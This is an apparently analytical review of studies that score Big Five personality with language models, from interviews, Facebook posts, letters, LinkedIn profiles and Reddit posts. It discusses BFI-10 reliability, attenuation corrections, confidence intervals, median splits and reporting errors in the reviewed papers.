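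The October 2026 article has very different results. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on data from 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest, about 104 people. They did this twice with the same settings.

| Trait | GPT-5 Mini, no training | Best embedding model | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .16 | .57 | .69 and .72 |
| Agreeableness | .07 | .53 | .63 and .63 |
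| Neuroticism | −.03 | .25 | .42 and .40 |
| Extraversion | −.09 | .25 | .39 and .17 |
| Openness | −.03 | .06 | −.09 and −.14 |

With 104 people, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of .72 runs from about .61 to .80, so chance in the test sample doesn't explain the result. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model how language relates to questionnaire scores. If that is right, the transcripts contain much more information about conscientiousness and agreeableness than the models used without fine-tuning.

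Another possible explanation is that the model predicts people's scores by recognising their group, without learning anything about them as individuals. The five groups talk about different things, so a model can easily tell a firefighter from a first-year student. Knowing the group would help predict scores if the groups' averages also differ. Suppose the sample consisted of two equal groups whose average conscientiousness differed by two points. Given the overall standard deviation of 1.30, predicting scores from group alone would give a correlation of .77.

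Some of the results fit this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues trained an embedding model on samples of 82 to 414 people, its correlation for conscientiousness was highest with 82 people, at .58, and fell to .48 with all 414. A model can learn to tell five groups apart from a few dozen examples, but it should need more to pick up subtle signs of personality. The researchers suggest instead that they should have adjusted the regression's settings for each sample size. They report correlations only for the pooled sample, and correlations within each group would show which explanation is right.

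The self-reports themselves look strange. The average conscientiousness score was 2.74, while German adults averaged 4.15 on the same two items. People who are ill, injured or in their first year at college may think less well of themselves, but the gap is very large. The spread is odd too, because the standard deviation of 1.30 and the alpha of .693 imply that answers to the two items varied more than they would if everyone had picked one of the five options at random. Many people must have chosen the extremes, some calling themselves thorough and hardworking and others the opposite. The groups may really differ that much, or the researchers may have made an error when they scored and combined the five datasets. The pilot's mistake with "is reserved" makes such an error plausible.

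If there was one, it would also affect the untrained models' results. It could explain why they seemed to overrate people's conscientiousness and why some of their correlations were negative.

### The student who rated herself as reserved

To show how a model goes wrong, the supplement reproduces GPT-5 Mini's chain-of-thought answer for a college student.

| Trait | Model | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
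| Extraversion | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Agreeableness | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Neuroticism | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Openness | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The student had just been through sorority recruitment, with long days of meeting people, dancing, posing for photos and going to dinners, and was thrilled when a sorority accepted her. The model rated her extraversion at 4.5, and its explanation cited these events and her talkative style. The explanation also included the caveat that recruitment week strongly shapes a person's behaviour, but the rating was still high.

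A BFI-10 extraversion score of 2.0 means her answer to "is reserved" was two points higher than her answer to "is outgoing, sociable", for example 4 and 2. The model's score was 2.5 points higher than hers. Random error is unlikely to account for the whole gap, because the error in one person's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.6 points in a general adult sample.

Zhu and colleagues think the model treated a temporary state as a lasting trait. Personality is how someone usually behaves, but the interviews are about particular days and events, often emotional ones. For example, a person who is usually reserved can have a very sociable week.

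This is plausible, but it isn't the only way to read the case. The student chose to join a sorority, which reserved people probably do less often, so the model had some reason to rate her as outgoing, and her friends might have agreed. Her self-report may also partly reflect how she felt that week. She filled in the BFI-10 in the same session, after what she called a "super stressful" time, and described herself as disagreeable, disorganised and very nervous.

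### Other explanations

The researchers also point out that the models had only text, while people judging someone's personality can hear their tone of voice and notice how they respond to others. The September preprint suggests that extraversion was especially hard to judge because one person does most of the talking. But if the fine-tuned model's results are real, missing voice cues can't explain why the models without fine-tuning did so badly on conscientiousness and agreeableness, because the fine-tuned model also had only text.

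The BFI-10 is another possible cause. In the December article, Zhu and colleagues write that its "coarse-grained measurement" may "cap achievable accuracy" and that it contains measurement error. Liu objects that they didn't estimate how high a correlation could be, so readers can't tell whether .25 is poor or close to the maximum. The October 2026 article reports alphas from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness, which are part of what such an estimate requires.

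The fine-tuned model reached .63 for agreeableness when predicting the same BFI-10 scores, while untrained GPT-5 Mini reached .07. Whatever the fine-tuned model learned, noise in the BFI-10 can't explain why the untrained one scored so close to zero. The questionnaire may be a larger part of the problem for openness, where every method did badly except one kind of fine-tuning that reached about .25.

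### From "gold standard" to "reference labels"

The researchers changed how they described the BFI-10 scores as the work went on. They called them the "golden standard" in the pilot and "gold-standard" or "ground-truth" scores in the two preprints. In the December article they mostly used "reference labels" or "self-report reference", although the supplement still marks the student's scores "GT", for ground truth. By October 2026, they were writing that a model's estimates should count as predictions of self-reports, "not as direct measurements of personality itself".

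This is a more accurate description of what the study tested, since a low correlation with a self-report means only that the two disagree.

The papers also contain several smaller mistakes. A table in the July preprint labels item 5 "is full of energy", which isn't in the BFI-10, and attributes the low correlation to people not always sounding enthusiastic. The model actually received the correct item, "has few artistic interests". The preprint also prints a step-by-step prompt as the prompt without reasoning, so its two prompts are almost identical. The supplement has a prompt without the reasoning steps. The preprint names the wrong model for the stability test, GPT-4o Mini, which the December article corrects to GPT-4.1 Mini. One mistake remains in that article, which gives DeepSeek's share of near matches on "tends to find fault with others" as both 88% and 39%.

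### The age of the models

All the models were small or mid-sized, and the newest, GPT-5 Mini, came out in August 2025. Companies have since released much more capable models, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark with one from 2026. A larger model might be better at telling whether someone is generally sociable or just had a sociable week, and would probably need no training on the interviews. Other researchers can't easily test this, because the Kent State group keeps the interviews private to protect the participants.

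## How much of the weak interview result the BFI-10 can explain

Measurement error in the BFI-10 explains only a small part of the weak results in the interview benchmark. For conscientiousness, it probably lowered the correlation from about .30 to .25. For neuroticism, extraversion and openness, the best model's correlations were so close to zero that BFI-10 scores would have to be almost pure noise to hide good predictions.

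### Correcting the correlations

The attenuation formula divides an observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. The table applies it to the correlations that *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* reports for GPT-4.1 Mini on 518 interviewees. The corrected values were calculated for this report. They use the retest reliabilities of German students (.77 for conscientiousness) and German adults (.59), and the alphas of the Chinese students in Zhang and colleagues' study (.36). The last column shows how low the BFI-10's reliability would have to be to produce the observed correlation if the model's estimates actually correlated .50 with the trait.

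| Trait | Observed r | Corrected, students' retest | Corrected, adults' retest | Corrected, Chinese alpha | Reliability needed for a true r of .50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .25 | .29 | .33 | .42 | .25 |
| Agreeableness | .13 | .17 | .19 | .26 | .07 |
| Neuroticism | .07 | .08 | .09 | .09 | .02 |
| Extraversion | .04 | .04 | .05 | .06 | under .01 |
| Openness | .02 | .02 | .03 | .04 | under .01 |

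The correction for unreliability multiplies the observed correlation, so a value near zero stays near zero. Even for agreeableness, 93% of the variation in BFI-10 scores would have to be noise, a reliability of about .07, to reduce a true correlation of .50 to .13. All published reliabilities for the two agreeableness items among German or Chinese respondents are far higher.

The formula accounts only for random error. If the researchers had scored conscientiousness backwards for a fifth of the participants, the observed correlation would shrink by at least two fifths. Alpha would not reveal the mistake, because each person's two answers would still agree. Such a mistake is possible, given the odd distribution of self-reports in this dataset.

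### Which reliability fits a same-day questionnaire

For conscientiousness, the choice of reliability determines whether the model's estimates account for about 8% of the variation in true scores (a correlation of .29) or about 17% (a correlation of .42). That choice depends on which parts of a BFI-10 score the model could have picked up from the interview.

| Part of the score | Retest reliability treats it as | Alpha treats it as | Could the interview reveal it? |
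|---|---|---|---|
| The lasting trait | signal | signal | Yes |
| The person's mood that day | error | signal | Yes, if the interview is on the same day |
| A lasting personal reading of one item | signal | error | Rarely |
| Slips and chance | error | error | No |

Zhu and colleagues' participants answered the BFI-10 in the same session as the interview. Someone having an awful week may talk about it at length and also rate themselves as more nervous than usual. That temporary change counts as error in retest reliability, although the model could have detected it from the interview. The right reliability for judging how well a model can predict that day's answers is therefore probably higher than the retest figure. With a reliability of .85, for example, the corrected correlation would be .27.

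The retest reliability is too high for judging how well the model detects lasting conscientiousness. It includes people's stable quirks in reading "does a thorough job", which a single rating of the whole trait can hardly reflect. Alpha leaves out these quirks but includes mood. When the interview and questionnaire take place on the same day, mood can also raise the correlation between them, and dividing by the reliability makes that gain larger. It would be better to have people answer the questionnaire again some weeks later and compare the model's estimates with their second answers. Park, Zou and colleagues did this with questions about social attitudes in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), and the ranking of their methods stayed the same.

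The corrected correlation is .30 when using the interviewees' own alpha for conscientiousness, .693. The Chinese students' alpha of .36 doesn't apply to the interviewees, partly because the students' scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.69 compared with 1.30. If random error were the same size in both groups, an alpha of .36 among the students would correspond to about .82 among the interviewees.

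Rammstedt and John's comparisons with friends' ratings and with the NEO-PI-R imply reliabilities of .52 to .62, which give corrected values of .32 to .35. For conscientiousness, the most defensible corrected value is therefore about .30, and .35 is a high estimate.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, show how much the choice of reliability estimates can matter. They gave language models a Taiwanese student's answers to one questionnaire and had the models answer six others as that student. They used a slope to measure whether the models exaggerate the correlations between psychological scales, with values above 1 meaning exaggeration. Before calculating it, they corrected the human correlations for unreliability. With one alpha for each whole questionnaire, the slope averaged 1.26 for models with at least 7 billion parameters. With separate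 alphas for 16 subscales, including four BFI-10 traits at .30 to .60, it dropped to 0.79, so the same models seemed to understate the correlations.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that the BFI-10's alphas are too low and therefore lead to over-correction, but their numbers only partly support this. The slope was still 0.92 after they dropped the four subscales with the lowest alphas, and it rose above 1 only when they kept just the five with alphas of .80 or more. The correction with whole questionnaires is also problematic, because a single alpha for ten items about five different traits has no clear meaning. In a similar study, *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), the exaggeration almost disappeared after the correction.

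### Sampling error

With 518 people, a correlation of .25 has a 95% confidence interval from about .17 to .33, so the sampling uncertainty is larger than the difference between the observed .25 and the corrected .30. The interval for agreeableness runs from .05 to .22, and the intervals for the other three traits include zero. The .25 is also the highest of 20 correlations, for four models and five traits, so chance probably raised it a little.

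Sampling error and an unreliable questionnaire can both make the observed correlations too low. Dividing the upper end of each interval by the square root of the lowest of the three reliabilities allows for both, and gives .21 for neuroticism, .17 for extraversion and .20 for openness. Even in this worst case, the model's true correlations on these traits would be weak.

Small differences between models mean little. For conscientiousness, GPT-4.1 Mini's correlation with the BFI-10 is .25 and Llama's is .22, a difference of about one standard error. The gap between the best and worst models on that trait, .25 and .15, is probably real. The models rated the same people and largely agreed with each other, so comparisons between them are more precise than their separate intervals suggest. If two models' ratings correlate .74, the standard error of the difference between their correlations with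 the BFI-10 is about .03, compared with .06 for models tested on separate groups.

Reliability estimates also have sampling error, which carries over to the corrected correlations, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns about its own corrections. The correction is less trustworthy when reliability is low. The Chinese alpha of .36, from 256 people, has a 95% interval of about .19 to .50, which would put the corrected correlation for conscientiousness anywhere from .35 to .58. The students' retest reliability of .77, from 184 people, gives a range of only .28 to .30.

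### Reliability ceilings in other studies

Researchers who study predictions from text don't all calculate the ceiling in the same way. *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* uses the reliability itself as the ceiling. It estimates people's harmony and satisfaction in life from their written descriptions and compares the estimates with their scores on rating scales. The estimates correlated .85 with the harmony scale, which had reliabilities of .71 to .84. The review *Beyond rating scales* describes this correlation as approaching the theoretical limit.

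The .85 is slightly above the stated limit because that limit is too low. The correct limit is the square root of the reliability, which is up to .92 for the harmony scale. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how people and image models judge whether pictures look authentic, also includes the model's own reliability, so its limit is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

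By that rule, the ceiling for conscientiousness in the interviews is .88 with the students' retest reliability, .77 with the German adults' and .60 with the Chinese alpha. GPT-4.1 Mini's reliability hardly matters for conscientiousness, since its scores were almost identical in repeated runs. Its agreeableness scores were less stable, with a reliability of about .59 for a single run. Correcting for both sources of noise, using the students' retest reliability, raises the agreeableness correlation to .23. This estimates the correlation that averaging many runs could give, and a single run is noisier.

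Park, Zou and colleagues had models answer the BFI-44 on people's behalf and used those people's own consistency as a benchmark. When participants retook the questionnaire two weeks later, their trait scores differed by 0.30 points on average. For a BFI-10 score with a reliability of .75 and a standard deviation of 0.9, the average difference should be about 0.51 points, so even a person's own earlier score wouldn't predict their next one very closely.

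Park, Zou and colleagues report much higher correlations than the interview benchmark, but the two aren't comparable because they correlated the five scores within each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting that everyone is more agreeable than neurotic, since most people rate themselves that way. Models given only a person's age, gender and similar details reached .73, although their average error was no smaller than that of predicting the sample average for everyone. Correcting for unreliability changed the results by only .01 to .03 because the BFI-44 is reliable, with trait scores on the two occasions correlating .88 across people.

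Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, reviewed 220 papers on predicting personality from digital records. Only a fifth kept separate data for training, validation and testing. The highest credible correlations with self-reports in those papers were between .42 and .48, depending on the trait. Novikov and colleagues cite retest reliabilities of .67 to .85 for Big Five questionnaires, and correcting for even the lowest of these would raise .48 only to .58. Weak agreement between predicted and self-reported personality is therefore older than language models and isn't confined to ten-item questionnaires.

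### Friends faced the same questionnaire

The ratings of friends and partners correlated with BFI-10 self-reports at .44, averaged over the five traits. The same average for GPT-4.1 Mini is .10. Noise in the self-reports lowered both figures, so it can't explain the difference between them. Friends and partners did have an advantage, because Rammstedt and John's participants were students, whose answers are more stable than those of German adults. At the reliabilities of German adults, .44 would be about .39.

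The friends' uncorrected .44 would be .73 if corrected with the same alpha, so it is not equivalent to the model's corrected .42.

A longer questionnaire might have raised the models' correlations too, since the friends' agreement with self-reports rose from .44 on the BFI-10 to .56 on the BFI-44. If the models' correlations rose by the same proportion, conscientiousness would go from .25 to .32 and agreeableness from .13 to .17.

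Friends' ratings agreed less with self-reports in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, where Peters and Matz (2024) asked Facebook friends of 68 people to fill in a different ten-item questionnaire about them. The correlation was .30 on average and between .20 and .38 for individual traits. With so few people, each of these figures could easily be off by .2.

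A model that reads one interview is closer to a stranger than to a friend, so even .30 may be a demanding standard. Novikov and colleagues cite research in which strangers agreed with people's self-reports much less than close acquaintances did. The strangers did agree with each other, as the language models did.

### A sixty-item questionnaire gave similar results

If the BFI-10 were the main problem, models should do much better against a long questionnaire. In *From direct scoring to cue integration* (Yang and Li, 2026), 374 people, mostly young employees at workplace training sessions, answered the 60-item BFI-2, which had alphas of .82 to .89 in this group. About a day later, they looked at a picture with numbered characters and spoke about which one was most like them at work, with family and with friends, and which they liked most and least. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2 then scored the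 transcripts without training on the participants' results.

| Trait | Interviews, BFI-10, GPT-4.1 Mini | Picture task, BFI-2, GPT-5.4 | Picture task, BFI-2, DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .04 | .46 | .47 |
| Agreeableness | .13 | .18 | .18 |
| Conscientiousness | .25 | .09 | .04 |
| Neuroticism | .07 | .13 | .05 |
| Openness | .02 | .14 | .11 |

The results were about as weak as in the interviews on every trait except extraversion, although the questionnaire had six times as many items as the BFI-10. The extraversion result was much stronger, probably because the task asked people to place themselves in a social scene. Noise in the BFI-10 can't explain that difference, since extraversion is one of its most reliable scales. The two studies also differ in language, models and the amount of speech, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questionnaire.

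The models also overrated people in both studies. The 38 participants with the lowest agreeableness scores averaged 2.4 on Yang and Li's nine-point scale, and DeepSeek rated them 6.7. Measurement error makes the lowest scores too low on average, but with an alpha of .83 it explains only about 0.6 points of the gap.

### The error in one person's score

If BFI-10 scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 and a reliability of .75, which is a fairly favourable assumption, the standard error of a single score is 0.9 × √(1 − .75), or 0.45 points. With the interviewees' own figures for conscientiousness, it is 0.72 points.

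If a woman's true extraversion score is 3.4 and scores from 2.5 to 3.5 count as moderate, her observed score will fall outside that band in about four cases in ten, nearly always above it. In those cases, a model that estimated her score at exactly 3.4 would be marked wrong.

BFI-10 scores come in half-point steps, so the outcome also depends on how the researcher classifies scores that fall on a border. If her score is rounded to the nearest possible value, she has about a 30% chance of scoring 3.0, a 41% chance of scoring 3.5, a 22% chance of scoring 4.0 or more, and a 7% chance of scoring 2.5 or less.

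### What the categories do to match rates and kappa

Zhu and colleagues sorted self-reports into low (1 to 2), moderate (3) and high (4 to 5). This rule suits single answers but leaves trait scores of 2.5 and 3.5 without a category. Under it, the woman in the example would count as moderate in only 30% of cases and would have no category in almost half of them.

The next table shows how much this matters for a whole sample with an assumed average of 3.0 and standard deviation of 0.9. Scores are rounded to the nearest half point. The last column is the match rate of a model that rates everyone as moderate.

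| Treatment of 2.5 and 3.5 | Low | Moderate | High | No category | Match rate if the model always says moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both out | 20% | 22% | 20% | 38% | 35% |
| Count 2.5 as moderate and 3.5 as high | 20% | 41% | 39% | – | 41% |
| Count both as moderate | 20% | 60% | 20% | – | 60% |

The second row applies the cut-offs that the researchers used for the models' scores. With these cut-offs, a perfectly symmetrical group appears to have twice as many high scorers as low scorers. A match rate therefore means little unless the researchers report how they classified half points. Kappa is less misleading, because a model that always predicts moderate gets a kappa of 0 under all three rules.

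Noise limits kappa too. Suppose a model knew everyone's true score, and the researchers sorted both the true scores and the BFI-10 scores into three groups, with cutoffs at 2.5 and 3.5. With the same average and standard deviation, and ignoring half points, the model would put 72% of people in the same group as the BFI-10 if the questionnaire's reliability is .75, for a kappa of .57. With a reliability of .59, the match rate would be 64% and kappa .44. Even a perfect model would do no better than "good" by the psychiatric convention.

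The real models matched 23% to 49% of people, and their highest kappa was .11. An unbiased model whose estimates correlate .25 with the self-reports should have a kappa of about .10 and a match rate of about 41%. The highest kappa therefore adds almost no information beyond the correlation for conscientiousness. Removing the questionnaire's noise would raise the correlation to .29 but kappa only to about .12. The match rates well below 41% are mostly due to the models rating people too highly.

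### Single items as targets

If the model predicts each of the ten answers, it rates the same statements as the person, so a score isn't wrong just because the questionnaire covered a different part of the trait. But one answer is noisier than the average of two. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the German adults' retest reliability of .59 for conscientiousness implies a reliability of about .42 for each of its two items. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a higher figure, a correlation of .61 between the answers 2,058 people gave to the same 49 questions about four weeks apart.

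With these reliabilities, the highest possible correlation with a single answer is .65 to .78. Correcting for unreliability would raise the best result on a single item, .27 for "tends to be lazy", to between .35 and .42. Matching the exact answer is harder still. When Park, Zou and colleagues' participants retook the BFI-44 after two weeks, they gave the same answer to an item only 58% of the time, so a model that had memorised their first answers would match only 58% of their second ones.

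Zhu and colleagues report that Llama put 62% of people in the right category for the single item "is reserved", with a mean absolute error of 2.1 points. At least one of these figures is probably wrong. Two whole-number answers in the same category can differ by at most one point, so an average error of 2.1 would require nearly all the matching answers to be one point off and nearly all the others to be four points off, the maximum.

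### Which claims the scores can support

The BFI-10 is good enough to show that the untrained models' rankings of these people did not match the people's self-descriptions well. It can also show that models rate people too highly on average, because random error nearly cancels out across 518 people, leaving a standard error of about 0.04 points in the group average. Both findings hold only if the researchers scored the questionnaires correctly.

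Random error in the BFI-10 self-reports adds to every model's squared error. Based on the interviewees' standard deviation and alpha, it accounts for about a fifth of GPT-4.1 Mini's mean squared error on conscientiousness. On openness, it could account for as much as half, because most people scored near the middle and alpha was only .43. We can therefore learn little about a model from a low error on openness, or from a modest difference in error between two models.

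The scores can't show whether a model misjudged a particular person. Even for the student whom GPT-5 Mini rated 2.5 points more extraverted than she rated herself, it would take other evidence, such as ratings from her friends, to tell which rating was closer to the truth. The BFI-10 has no items on kindness or intellectual curiosity, so it can't test whether a model recognises them. It also can't show whether the interviews reveal enough about personality.

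## Facebook posts, LinkedIn profiles and essays compared with other questionnaires

Language models have also estimated personality from Facebook posts, LinkedIn profiles, letters, Reddit posts and essays. Most of these studies used a longer questionnaire than the BFI-10, with up to 100 items, but most correlations with self-reports were still between .1 and .35, not far from the best result in the interview benchmark (.25). The highest correlations came from the longest questionnaire, though differences in the studies' texts, participants and models seem to matter more than questionnaire length.

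### Facebook posts and a 100-item questionnaire

*Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, by Peters and Matz, used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered psychological tests between 2007 and 2012. They chose 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-item IPIP questionnaire, with 20 items per trait, and had posted at least 200 status updates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading OpenAI models of 2023, rated each person's latest 200 updates in blocks of 20, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers did this three times and averaged the ratings.

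GPT-4's estimates correlated .31 with the self-reports on average, and GPT-3.5's correlated .27. An earlier program that other researchers had trained on Facebook posts for this purpose had reached .37. The GPT models came close to their best results with far fewer than 200 status updates, although an update averaged only 17 words.

GPT-4 also exaggerated differences between men and women. On the questionnaire, women rated themselves about 0.15 standard deviations more agreeable than men, going by the test statistics that Peters and Matz report. In GPT-4's estimates, the gap was about 0.9. The correlations stayed much the same within each gender, but the exaggeration made the estimates for men less accurate.

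### Facebook posts and a ten-item questionnaire

Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, ran a similar study with a much shorter questionnaire, the TIPI, which has two items per trait. In 2018, 1,214 Italian Facebook users, most aged 18 to 25, completed it. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o later rated each person's posts from the previous two years, ten times for each year. The table compares the average of all these ratings with GPT-4's results from the older study.

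| Trait | GPT-4, 20 items per trait | Both models, 2 items per trait | The same, corrected with alpha | Alpha of the two items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .33 | .20 | .31 | .42 |
| Extraversion | .32 | .23 | .27 | .70 |
| Agreeableness | .32 | .14 | .24 | .32 |
| Neuroticism | .29 | .13 | .18 | .53 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .17 | .23 | .56 |

The correlations with the ten-item questionnaire averaged .17. Correcting them for unreliability raises the average to .25 with alpha, but only to about .20 with the TIPI's retest reliability of .72.

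The questionnaire's length accounts for between a quarter and somewhat over half of the gap between Peters and Matz's average of .31 and the Italian study's average of .17. A 20-item scale whose items correlate .30 with each other has a reliability of about .90. If Peters and Matz had used a scale with a reliability of .72, their average should have dropped to about .28, and with the TIPI's average alpha of .51, to .23.

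The rest could come from other differences between the studies. The Italian participants had posted about 94 times in two years, fewer than half the number of posts GPT-4 read per person in the older study. The posts were in another language, and Marengo and colleagues held age and sex constant when they calculated the correlations.

A year of someone's posts is also a noisy sample of how they usually write. When the models rated the same person's posts from two consecutive years, the extraversion estimates for the two years correlated .57. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average over both years has a reliability of about .73. Correcting the extraversion result for this noise and for the TIPI's alpha raises it from .23 to about .32, so the relationship would be modest even with unlimited posts and a perfectly reliable questionnaire.

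Marengo and colleagues also report that the models explained 72% of the variance in openness relative to random guesses, although the correlation was only .20. Random guessing from 1 to 7 is a very weak benchmark because the spread of the guesses adds at least 3 to the mean squared error. Always answering 4 avoids this, so its error would have been at most about 3.3 for conscientiousness and 2.6 for extraversion. The models' best results were 5.2 and 3.1, so the constant answer would have beaten them on both traits.

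In both Facebook studies, the models rated people as less agreeable and less conscientious than the people rated themselves. In the interview benchmark, the models' ratings of both traits were higher than the self-ratings. The two Facebook questionnaires had 2 and 20 items per trait, so brevity can't be the cause. People may complain and joke more on Facebook than with an interviewer.

### The same long questionnaire with much weaker results

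A third Facebook study shows that a long questionnaire doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2025), in *How effective are Large Language Models (LLMs) at inferring people's personality*, used myPersonality data with scores from the same 100-item questionnaire. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral on 250 users, and the correlations between the models' estimates and the questionnaire scores were mostly below .1.

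With 250 people, the standard error of a correlation is about .06, so chance can't explain a fall from .31 to below .1. These users had about 40 updates each, but Peters and Matz reached a large share of their accuracy with only 20. However, their participants had to have posted at least 200 times, and such active users may reveal more about themselves. The instructions also differed. In some versions, Popa and colleagues told the model to pretend to be the user and fill in a questionnaire.

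### Letters that people read too

Unlike the interview benchmark, *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (2023) compared ChatGPT with human readers. Each of 155 Czech participants completed the BFI-44 and wrote four letters of about 200 words: a job application, a letter from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. ChatGPT and two human raters judged the writers' personality from the letters, and the participants' partners also rated them on the BFI-44.

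ChatGPT rated five traits from each of four letters, which gave 20 correlations with the self-reports. Only three were significant and above .2: extraversion in the apology, agreeableness in the complaint and conscientiousness in the holiday letter. None of the letters gave a usable estimate of neuroticism or openness.

ChatGPT's correlations were about as good as one human rater's and better than the other's, but all three did poorly. The BFI-44 is reliable enough to detect a moderate relationship, so a stranger can probably learn little about personality from a 200-word letter. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* reports that the raters and partners in this study consistently outperformed the model. That may be true of the low, medium and high categories the study also used, but it doesn't fit the raters' correlations.

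### LinkedIn profiles and Copilot

Recruiters have a commercial interest in this kind of inference because they often read applicants' LinkedIn profiles. For *In the Blink of an AI*, Härtel gave 406 profiles to Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, and asked it to rate the owners' Big Five traits, narcissism and intelligence, then repeated the procedure.

Copilot's ratings correlated with test scores at .24 for intelligence and .20 for both openness and extraversion. For less visible traits, the ratings did no better than chance. Härtel, Schuler and Back had earlier measured the intelligence of 406 LinkedIn users with aptitude tests. If the new study used the same people, as seems likely, its highest correlation is with an aptitude test rather than a self-report. A profile lists degrees and jobs, so intelligence may be easier to guess from it than most personality traits.

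Correlations between the two runs ranged from .31 to .81, depending on the trait. With a reliability of .31, a single rating can't correlate above .56 with anything, even if the questionnaire is perfect. Researchers can easily fix this by averaging ten such runs, which would raise the reliability to about .82, although a near-zero correlation with the questionnaire would stay near zero.

Human readers do about as well. In *Personality perception based on LinkedIn profiles*, people who read profiles judged their owners' extraversion and tendency towards self-presentation with correlations of .24 to .29. Härtel concludes that claims about reading personality from LinkedIn are overoptimistic and could lead to invalid hiring decisions. He also found that Copilot rated people too favourably and disadvantaged some demographic groups.

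### Reddit posts and self-posted test results

*Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used 935,102 Reddit posts by 1,568 people from PANDORA, a public dataset. PANDORA's personality scores are a mixture of raw scores, percentiles and verbal descriptions, all placed on a scale from 0 to 100.

Mixing raw scores with percentiles causes errors that a longer questionnaire wouldn't remove. If most people score 75 on agreeableness, someone with a raw score of 60 might be at the 15th percentile, so the data could list that person as either 60 or 15.

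The researchers turned each post into an embedding and trained a small neural network to predict its author's scores. The network's mean squared error was on average 45% lower than that of GPT-4o, which rated the posts without training. However, a trained network learns the average score on each trait, which was only 39.5 for conscientiousness, and GPT-4o did not have access to these averages. GPT-4o's prompt also described the text as a person's answers to five questions, although the text came from Reddit posts.

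The way the researchers divided the data may have helped the network even more. They treated every post as a separate example and used 80% of them for training. If they split the posts at random, nearly everyone in the test data also had posts in the training data, about 480 on average. The network could then recognise someone's style or favourite topics and recall their score. Putting all of a person's posts in either the training data or the test data would prevent this.

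Maharjan and colleagues report correlations as high as .63, but these are between the embeddings and categories of words, such as words about politics. They don't measure how well the network predicted personality.

### Would a longer questionnaire raise the scores?

The table puts the studies that report correlations with full questionnaire scores next to the interview benchmark, in order of questionnaire length.

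| Text | People | Items per trait | Model | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 518 | 2 (BFI-10) | GPT-4.1 Mini | .02 to .25 |
| Italian Facebook posts | 1,214 | 2 (TIPI) | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | .13 to .23 |
| Czech letters | 155 | 8 to 10 (BFI-44) | ChatGPT | mostly below .20 |
| Facebook posts, about 40 per person | 250 | 20 (IPIP) | GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral | mostly below .10 |
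| Facebook posts, 200 per person | 1,000 | 20 (IPIP) | GPT-4 | .26 to .33 |

The two Facebook studies with 20 items per trait gave the best and nearly the worst results in the table. The difference between them is larger than the effect one would expect from the number of items. If items correlate .30 with each other, going from 2 items to 20 should raise a correlation of .22 to about .31, and it can't turn a correlation near zero into a useful one.

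A fair test would change only the questionnaire. Peters and Matz's participants answered 20 items per trait, so a researcher could score the same people on 2, 6 or all 20 and compare each score with the same GPT-4 estimates. Bakker and Lelkes used this approach to study political opinions, but none of the studies in the table did.

### High and low labels

Many other studies divide people into "high" and "low" on each trait instead of using their scores, and count how often the model gives the right label. They usually do this because their data includes only labels. The most popular collection, *Essays*, contains about 2,400 texts by psychology students who wrote down whatever came to mind. Its public version gives only labels. Its publishers made these with a median split, labeling the half of the students with the higher scores "high" and the rest "low".

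A median split throws away information. Someone just above the median gets the same label as the most extraverted person in the group, and a different label from someone who scored almost the same. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and code the labels as +1 and −1. The average distance of a score from 0 is then √(2/π), or about .80. If a model's estimates correlate r with the scores, their covariance with the labels is r multiplied by this average distance. The labels also have a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation becomes

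r with the labels = .80 × r with the scores

A median split therefore cuts the correlation by about a fifth. A questionnaire with a reliability of .64 would do the same, since the square root of .64 is .80. After a median split, a 20-item scale with a reliability of .90 limits correlations about as much as an unsplit scale with a reliability of .57, which is roughly what three items per trait provide.

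Splitting scores into high and low groups weakens correlations more when the groups are uneven. For normally distributed scores, the fraction of the correlation that remains is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people labelled high. A 50/50 split keeps 80% of the correlation, a 70/30 split keeps 76%, and a 90/10 split keeps 58%.

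The model also usually answers only high or low, which loses more information. For the next table, we assume that both sets of labels divide people in half.

| r between full scores | r if only the questionnaire is split | r if both are split | Share of matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .08 | .06 | 53% |
| .20 | .16 | .13 | 56% |
| .30 | .24 | .19 | 60% |
| .40 | .32 | .26 | 63% |
| .50 | .40 | .33 | 67% |

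An accuracy of 60% and a correlation of .30 may represent the same result, even though the accuracy looks barely better than chance and the correlation looks respectable. For example, the trained program's correlation of .37 on Facebook posts corresponds to an accuracy of only 62%.

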